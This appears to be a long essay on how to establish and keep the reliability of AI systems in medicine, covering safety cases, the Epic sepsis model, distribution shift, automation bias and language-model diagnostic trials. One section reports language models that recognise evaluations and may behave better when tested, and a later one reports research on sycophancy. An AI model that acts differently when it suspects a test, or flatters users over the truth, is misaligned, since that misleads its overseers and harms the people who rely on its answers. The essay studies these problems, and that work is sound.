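- It works for different groups of patients. Those signs of retinopathy are the same in people of every race, and the trial found no significant effect of race or sex on sensitivity.

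Evidence about design is especially useful for the last claim. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, and perhaps three of them had the disease, so the trial couldn't show how well the software works for Asian patients. But the software looks for the same lesions as an ophthalmologist, which is a reason to expect that it will work for them too.

Evidence about a system's design can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a system is acceptable if it fails no more than once in 10,000 cases. If the argument that its design is reliable is sound, it fails once in 100,000 cases. If the argument is unsound, it fails more than once in 10,000. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of cases the system must handle without failing before we can be 95% sure that the argument is sound.

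| Confidence in the design before testing | Clean cases needed if an unsound design fails once in 1,000 | Clean cases needed if an unsound design fails once in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 750 | 3,900 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 15,500 |

All four numbers are smaller than the 30,000 that the rule of three requires, but only because of assumptions that the tests don't check. Someone who is 90% confident without good reason will stop testing far too early. The assumption about how an unsound design would behave matters just as much, because a few hundred tests can expose a terrible system but not one that is only slightly too dangerous.

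Littlewood and Strigini accepted that careful methods make aviation software better, but worried that nobody could say by how much, let alone precisely enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The good record of airliners is some evidence that the methods work. It is weaker evidence about a new kind of system, because the record comes from designs that engineers understood and improved over decades.

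People who write safety cases also tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its recent safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. Fuel reaching a very hot pipe probably caused the fire, and a careful study should have found that danger. Leveson has argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is *unsafe*, and accept it only if they seriously try and fail.

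A safety case can also be mistaken about the people who use the system. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service, killing 346 people. More testing of the software alone wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the assumption was about pilots.

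The lack of a good theory of neural networks is another difficulty. Unlike many developers, the developers of IDx-DR can say what each detector is for, but they can't derive its error rate from its structure.

These objections are reasons to have outsiders challenge a safety case and to revise it as failures occur, but not to rely on testing alone, which can't show the required reliability in any realistic time. The objections also limit London's comparison with drugs. Trials of lithium could detect the benefits and harms that mattered most. For a car or an aircraft, the failures that matter most are too rare for any trial before release to detect, so people who accept the system have to rely partly on knowledge of how it works. Developers and certifiers therefore have a reason to understand the system, though passengers don't need to.

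### Language models that are usually right

Testers can describe a typical case for a screener because it has one task. That is harder for a language model, which takes almost any question. The model may also answer the same question differently on another day, so a score from one attempt at each question can hide a lot of inconsistency.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, so testers can see whether a model that gets one version right also gets the others right.

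Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues compared, the best five answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and related versions of a question, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model from a leading company scored 18.6% on this stricter measure. Each of the top five solved every group of questions at least once in four tries, so they were capable of answering correctly but didn't do so every time.

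Kelly and colleagues chose an easy kind of question for their exam, but included only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. A hospital therefore can't use the scores to estimate how often a model will fail on the hospital's own records, and the scores probably make the models look less consistent than they are on ordinary easy questions. The difference between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly is still important. If a clinic put 100 questions a day to a model with 97% accuracy, and the errors were independent, it would have a day without errors only about once in three weeks.

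Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. These results are a reason for caution in using a general-purpose model to read scans or retinal photographs, even if it does well on written medical cases, and a reason to test it on images from the clinic where staff will use it.

Asking a model the same question three times and taking the majority answer is an easy way to reduce errors, but it works only for some patterns of error. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent. A majority vote reduces its error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. Now suppose another model is always right on 94% of questions and right half the time on the other 6%. It also scores 97% on a single try, but a majority vote leaves its error rate at 3%, because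 the majority answer on the harder questions is still right only half the time. A buyer who sees only the single-try score can't tell the two models apart, so testers should repeat each question and publish the results for each one.

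## Whether reliability survives a change of place, time or version

Every test result comes from one version of a system, tested on particular patients with particular equipment during a particular period. The eye clinic will use its screener on other patients, perhaps with another camera, and sooner or later the maker will change the software. The old results are a good guide only if the screener remains as accurate after those changes.

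### How much errors may rise

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness using four terms. The target is what should stay stable, such as a screener's error rate. The modifier is what changes, such as the camera. The domain is the set of changes that count, perhaps three named camera models. The tolerance is how far the target may move. A system is robust if no change in the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance.

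For error rates, this becomes a bound. If *e*₀ is the error rate in the original test and *e*(*c*) is the error rate under condition *c*, the system is robust over a set of conditions *C*, with tolerance *α*, when

*e*(*c*) − *e*₀ ≤ *α* for every *c* in *C*

Freiesleben and Grote's formula limits both increases and decreases in error, but a clinic has no reason to object if its screener makes fewer errors than expected. They would tolerate much smaller changes in a system that advises doctors than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A low error rate *e*₀ also matters, because a screener that was wrong about 40% of patients everywhere would count as perfectly robust.

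The bound has to hold under every condition because an average across conditions can hide a failure in one of them. For example, a developer might test a screener on 500 patients, 50 of them at one small clinic (invented figures).

| Place | Patients | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small clinic | 50 | 15 | 70% |
| All other clinics | 450 | 5 | 98.9% |
| Total | 500 | 20 | 96% |

The developer can truthfully report 96% accuracy even though patients at the small clinic have a 30% chance of a wrong result. A tolerance of five percentage points would limit the acceptable error rate to 9%. Fifty patients are enough to reveal this failure, but only if the developer publishes each clinic's results separately. The bound also doesn't apply under conditions that the developer left out of *C*, so choosing which conditions to list raises the same problem that Buijsman identifies in choosing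 which cases to count.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had hardly tested it.

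In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* compares their results with Epic's. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, but the researchers found 0.63. Guessing scores 0.5. The counts at the alert level they examined were as follows.

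| Model's output | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in almost one in five hospital stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Doctors had also noticed many of the sepsis cases that the model flagged. Only 183 of the patients with alerts, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

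Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from how each side defined success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also used antibiotics as a predictor. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. A second hospital that repeated Epic's test with Epic's definition might also have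 got good results.

The model's performance also varied from place to place. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that outside tests of the model had produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning would be especially valuable at these hospitals.

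When Covid-19 arrived, the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Part of the rise came from cancelled operations, which left sicker patients on the wards, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by a third. The study didn't measure whether the extra alerts were correct. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

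Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The 2021 results therefore don't describe the second version, but they still matter because more than 100 healthcare organisations were using the first in August 2025.

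The new version also performed differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alert at 14 points out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If either had used the other's setting, it would have missed many more cases or raised many more false alarms. Even at the right settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

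Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version, without local tuning, at three hospitals around Boston. It scored 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly measure is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses have to respond to each alert as it comes. On the first measure, the new version scored only 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. A hospital therefore has to choose the target in Freiesleben and Grote's definition as carefully as it chooses the conditions.

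### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* points out that if we assume nothing about this difference, accuracy in use can be arbitrarily bad. The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or the disease may become more or less common. The meaning of the inputs can also change. A dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of Covid-19 in 2020, but less typical of the variants spreading in 2022.

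A change too small for anyone to notice can cause an AI system to make errors. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) shows the same retinal scan in three file formats. Software that outlines the layers of the eye succeeded with one file, drew a broken retina from another and missed a boundary in the third, because the files' pixels differed slightly. A hospital could cause this kind of error by upgrading the program that stores its scans, without changing the camera or the AI.

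Systems often lose accuracy in new places, but the size of the loss varies. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data. Chance alone would make about half do worse, so the figure suggests a real effect. Nearly a quarter of the algorithms lost at least 0.1 on the ranking measure. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of only six studies, includes some smaller losses. A system for chest scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and one for prostate scans fell from 0.95 to 0.91. A clinic has to test a system locally because it can't subtract a standard amount from the published accuracy.

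Some systems fail because they learned to rely on accidental cues. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined systems that seemed to detect Covid-19 accurately in chest X-rays but relied on features unrelated to the disease, and failed at new hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can mislead a system just as an obvious mark like the word "portable" can. A test at another hospital may not expose the problem, since the same cue may be present there too.

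People can also exploit these weaknesses deliberately. Freiesleben and Grote describe attacks that add invisible noise to a photograph of a harmless mole, causing the system to report cancer with high confidence. The leading explanation is that such systems use every pattern that helps them predict, including some that mean nothing to people, and attackers alter those patterns. An attack designed for one model often works on others, and the known defences stop only some attacks. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk because attackers look for the worst case. The risk matters more when someone would gain from fooling the system. Few people have a reason to fool a retinal screener, but a loan applicant may make small transactions just to raise a credit score.

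The remaining mechanism, underspecification, is harder to see. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Similarly, the equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours one of them.

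Suppose every diseased eye in a set of training photographs has both a lesion and a faint dark edge left by one clinic's camera. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values may produce one model that relies on the lesion and another that relies on the edge. Both score 95% on new photographs from the same clinics. With a different camera, the model that relies on the lesion still scores 95%, while the other may do little better than guessing. The developer could not have used the original test scores to choose between them.

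Underspecification differs from cases where the training data favor the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer system that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks reflected the doctors' own examination, so a model that didn't use them would have scored worse in testing. Every well-trained model would have the same fault, and the developer would need different data. An underspecified procedure may already be able to produce a good model.

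D'Amour and colleagues recommend telling these cases apart by training several models that differ only in arbitrary choices and giving them "stress tests". These tests might compare groups of patients, use images from a new device, or change one detail of an image and check whether the output changes. If the models' results differ widely, the procedure is underspecified. The researchers found such differences in every field they examined, including medical imaging, language and health records. Rudin hopes to find a simple model among the many that score equally well, but a developer choosing among so many may unknowingly pick a bad one.

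### New versions of the same system

Underspecification is a reason to test every new version, even if the developer has only repeated the old training procedure with more data. A second version can match the first one's accuracy and still make different mistakes. Suppose both versions assess the same 1,000 patients and each makes 50 mistakes. If they are never wrong about the same patient, they will disagree about 100 patients, and a nurse who has learned where the old version fails will be looking for the wrong errors.

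Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for the resulting problem, in which users can't tell why the system now gives a different output for the same input. They imagine a system that advises emergency doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months, the hospital upgrades its scanners, which changes the images, so the maker retrains the system. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice changes in many borderline cases. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates.

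Telling doctors about every technical change would overwhelm them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose measuring several properties of the system when the hospital adopts it and again after each update, then notifying users once the total difference passes a threshold. The notice could be one line on the screen saying which patients' recommendations may differ. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on choosing the right measurements. In the stroke example, overall accuracy hardly changed, so a threshold on it would trigger no warning. The hospital would have to measure recommendations for elderly patients separately, and it might not know to do so until something had gone wrong.

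If every update needed a new application to the regulator, makers would leave known faults in place for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore lets a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan". As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the maker sets out in the plan which changes it expects to make and how it will carry out and check them, and it also monitors performance in use. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment for an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, but not for changes the provider planned and documented at the original assessment.

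For a retinal screener, such a plan might allow retraining on photographs from new cameras, provided that each version detects the disease in at least 85% of a new sample of 200 patients who have it. The regulator would then be approving a procedure for producing versions, and its confidence in future versions would depend on how reliably that procedure rejected bad ones. This test would be too weak, because a version that really detected only 83% of cases would have about a one-in-four chance of passing. If the maker produced five such versions and tested each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passed would be about 77%. A plan therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure.

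### Systems that behave differently in tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests in the same laboratory would have produced the same wrong figure.

Language models can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, even if nobody programs them to. Safety evaluators reported in 2026 that some models wrote during an evaluation that the situation looked like a test. In some comparisons, newer models did this more often and also behaved better. The improvement may be genuine, or it may depend on signs of a test, and the scores alone can't show which.

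Suppose a model recognises 90% of test scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of scenarios. Users will see it ten times as often, assuming the model never mistakes real use for a test. A larger test won't help, because even 30,000 results without a failure bound the failure rate only in situations that resemble the test. Ordinary distribution shift may or may not affect a system's behaviour, but this model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

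Evaluators can build tests from records of real use, add or remove signs of a test to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and monitor the model at work. A change in behaviour under test is not a serious worry for the retinal screener, because the photograph it receives doesn't show why someone took it. But the clinic's staff know when they are in a trial, and may take better photographs than usual.

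### What monitoring can repair

If test results can go out of date, a clinic could keep auditing the system while using it. London's requirements include such audits. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a common arrangement in which a program compares recent inputs with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Staff then investigate, retrain the system or return to the previous version. The comparison can detect a new camera within days, without waiting to learn which patients were ill.

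A change in a model's inputs doesn't always cause errors, and errors can increase even when the inputs look the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against concluding that no shift has occurred just because two datasets look alike. For example, a hospital might start treating a disease differently, which could change the risk for patients with the same symptoms. Staff would have to compare predictions with outcomes to discover this.

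Outcomes may be slow to show that reliability has fallen. Suppose the eye clinic screens 1,000 patients a month and uses the one-in-ten audit of cleared patients described earlier. A software upgrade then doubles missed cases from nine to 18 a month. After three months, the audit will have found about five missed cases instead of the usual three or so. Chance alone would produce five or more about one time in seven at the old rate, so the clinic might not react. By then it would have cleared about 27 more patients with the disease than it would have without the upgrade.

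Using a system can also distort the evidence about it. The sepsis definition in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order both, which would have helped the alert count as correct. In the study, sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. The opposite can happen with other systems if a warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, because the warning will then look like a false alarm.

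A hospital can avoid both distortions by running a new version silently, with its scores hidden from staff, as the hospitals in the study by Tuttle and colleagues did. This gives evidence of how the version performs at that hospital before any patient depends on it, but it doesn't test how staff respond to the scores.

Monitoring therefore restores much of the case for verified reliability when errors are frequent, people discover them soon and someone has the authority to switch the system off. The University of Michigan met these conditions in 2020, although the warning came from nurses rather than a monitoring program. The case is weaker for the eye clinic's missed patients, and weakest for rare disasters, because the first sign of trouble may be the disaster itself. Even with monitoring, some people will be harmed before anyone corrects the fault, so it can't justify releasing a system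 without good evidence beforehand.

### Whether understanding helps to predict failure

Some of these failures were predictable from basic facts about the systems. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, which gave reason to doubt that it would warn doctors early. The second version can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and a hospital with slow laboratories could have foreseen this problem from the manual. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no blood count, so the study excluded them.

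Both predictions require the kind of general description that Schmidt and Blatt want developers to supply, not an explanation of individual outputs. DeGrave and colleagues went further and used explanation methods to find the cues their X-ray systems relied on.

Knowing the causes of a system's results can also show when those results should carry over. IDx-DR, for example, has separate detectors for each kind of lesion. It is harder to establish that a more opaque screener relies on lesions at all.

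Understanding is less useful for predicting how large a failure will be. Ong and colleagues used software trained on healthy eyes to outline a layer of blood vessels at the back of the eye. An eye specialist could have guessed that it would struggle with diseased eyes, and in one scan it mistook a swelling for the layer. But the specialist couldn't have said how often this would happen, or how many diseased scans the developers would need to correct it. Hardly anyone would have predicted that saving a scan in a different format would break the outline of a retina. A clinic could discover that fault by running some of the new files through the software before using the results for patients.

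## Whether users' trust follows reliability

A nurse can't easily tell a good screener from a mediocre one by using it. Suppose one screener for diabetic eye disease detects 90% of cases and another detects 70%, and 5% of her patients have the disease. Ten of her next 200 patients will have it, and the chance of catching at least nine of them is about 74% for the better screener and 15% for the worse one. If she thought the clinic was equally likely to have bought either screener, then learned that its screener had caught at least nine of the ten, she should be about 83% confident that it was the better one. To be nearly certain, she would need about 1,000 patients. Fifty of them would have the disease, and the chance of catching at least 41 would be 98% for the better screener and only 4% for the worse one.

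These figures assume that she finds out about every ill patient, but she usually hears only about the ones the screener caught, so it seems to her that neither screener has missed anybody. After 200 patients she will have heard of about seven confirmed cases from the worse screener or nine from the better one. She doesn't know how many patients were ill, so she can't tell whether seven is 70% of ten or nearly 90% of eight.

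### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Users often have other evidence, such as the image being assessed, that could reveal a system's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when such evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose the suggested ratings, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

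| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had fair reason to trust the system at first. It got its first ten cases right, which a system that was wrong 30% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of doing. The researchers then made the system less accurate, so its early record became misleading. Still, each radiologist had the mammogram to look at, and even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong.

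These numbers can't be applied to a hospital, because clinical systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient's care depended on the ratings in the experiment. The experiment also compared only right advice with wrong advice, so it didn't measure how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment that did include unaided reading. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 normal ratings both times. This is more encouraging about expertise than the mammogram experiment, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in 30 readings.

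A system can also mislead people by marking nothing. In a study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a possible reason from eye-tracking, which showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time with AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result is worrying for clinics that hope their staff will catch what the software misses.

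Agreement can be misleading too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they may not have looked at the image again.

All of this also happens with human advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent. People who are unsure tend to rely on advice. Unlike a human expert, though, one faulty software system can give its advice in hundreds of hospitals at once.

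### Doctors using language models

Doctors who know about these dangers are still vulnerable to them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

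Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians didn't have to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from the flawed advice.

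*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

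When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time. The assistant also ran silently in other consultations, and doctors who couldn't see its wrong suggestions made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, because the cases were hard for doctors and software in similar ways. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most the remaining 17 points, and that difference was not statistically significant. Studies that count every shared mistake as automation bias will exaggerate the bias.

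The doctors without the assistant had no reference materials either, so the benefit might be smaller in a real surgery. At least one of the paper's authors was affiliated with the assistant's maker.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that across 106 experiments, people using AI did significantly worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Hospitals often keep a doctor in charge of an AI system on the assumption that the two will correct each other's mistakes, and this result counts against that assumption.

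Suppose a doctor judges 80% of patients correctly, an AI system 90%, and the doctor using the system 86%. Whether the combination is an improvement depends on the alternative. If the law requires a doctor to decide, using the system raises accuracy by six percentage points. If the clinic could let the system decide alone, as it does with retinal screening, involving the doctor lowers accuracy by four points.

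According to MIT Sloan, the conditions in which people and AI do best together include tasks where people outperform the AI alone. That makes sense, because someone who is better at the task is more likely to know when to overrule the system. But it is awkward for human oversight, since fewer people will be better than the system they oversee as systems improve.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them can have involved modern chatbots. The pattern has since appeared with GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

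Here the physicians may have trusted the system too little. It was much better at these cases than they were, yet they gained almost nothing from having access to it. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, or wrote poor prompts. The study didn't test either explanation, and the two call for different remedies. Physicians who distrust good advice need evidence of the system's record, while those who write poor prompts need practice or a better interface.

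Other trials have had better results. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes one with 92 physicians and five cases that tested decisions about patient care as well as diagnosis. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the physicians with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions made less experienced physicians more accurate but did not improve specialists' accuracy. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

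People and AI can also complement each other without anyone having to decide how far to trust the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases. Combining the diagnoses of several doctors and several models gave more accurate results than either group alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. Pooling judgements protects doctors from persuasive but wrong advice. But it requires several opinions on each patient, which a small clinic may not have, and someone has to test how well the pooled answer performs.

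### Members of the public and chatbots

Lay users have less knowledge to judge an answer with. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

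When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario directly, the models' answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse at this than people without the models, and no better at choosing where to seek care.

Many users left out important symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. When the models did mention one, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

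The three models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Confirming this would require tests with real people. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the users, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them, which is another reason to be careful with results from simulated patients.

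People can't judge medical answers well by reading them. In an experiment reported in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated answers written by doctors or by a language model. They couldn't reliably tell which was which. On average, they rated the model's answers about as highly as the doctors', even when physicians had judged the model's answers inaccurate.

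### How sure people are of a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this kind of misjudgement more precisely. They showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They also extracted the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see.

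To compare confidence with accuracy, they sorted the answers into bands by confidence. If band *b* contains *n*<sub>*b*</sub> of the *N* answers, the calibration error is

Σ (*n*<sub>*b*</sub>/*N*) × |average confidence in band *b* − share correct in band *b*|

Suppose a user is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 45% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the user's confidence differs from the answers' accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points.

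In every group, people's calibration error was much larger than the model's. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they were too confident. But the researchers had chosen questions to vary widely in difficulty, and the two models that answered the multiple-choice ones were right only about half the time. People used to chatbots that are usually right might have overestimated these models for that reason alone.

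That excuse doesn't apply to the other result. Steyvers and colleagues also used the ranking measure from the pneumonia study to test how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people scored about 0.6.

For a high-stakes decision, users' ability to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones matters more than how closely their confidence matches its overall accuracy. Someone who is 50% sure of every answer from a model that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which answers are wrong. Lee and See had a similar reason for wanting trust to vary with capability as well as match it on average.

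Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one group, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. When a person gives a detailed answer, a user may reasonably take the detail as a sign of knowledge, since people find it hard to talk at length about things they know nothing about. But a language model can explain a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one.

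### Warmth and flattery

People also judge advisers by their manner. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) examines how making a model friendlier affects its accuracy. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment in which five language models were trained to give warmer answers. The training answers were rewritten under instructions to offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail the same. Even so, the warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim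 and Hafner (2026) add that warm models were 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

The warm models lost the most accuracy when users probably most needed good advice. The Decoder reports that, in the preprint's results, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models was more than twice as wide when users expressed sadness as when they expressed admiration. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a hospital that relied on those tests would have missed the problem. A patient might also have found the less accurate model more pleasant to talk to.

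Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy but did not measure trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on trust. In two experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model trusted it more than people who used a less flattering one did. They also rated its answers as better, were more likely to say they would return, and were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis found that the flattering model mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

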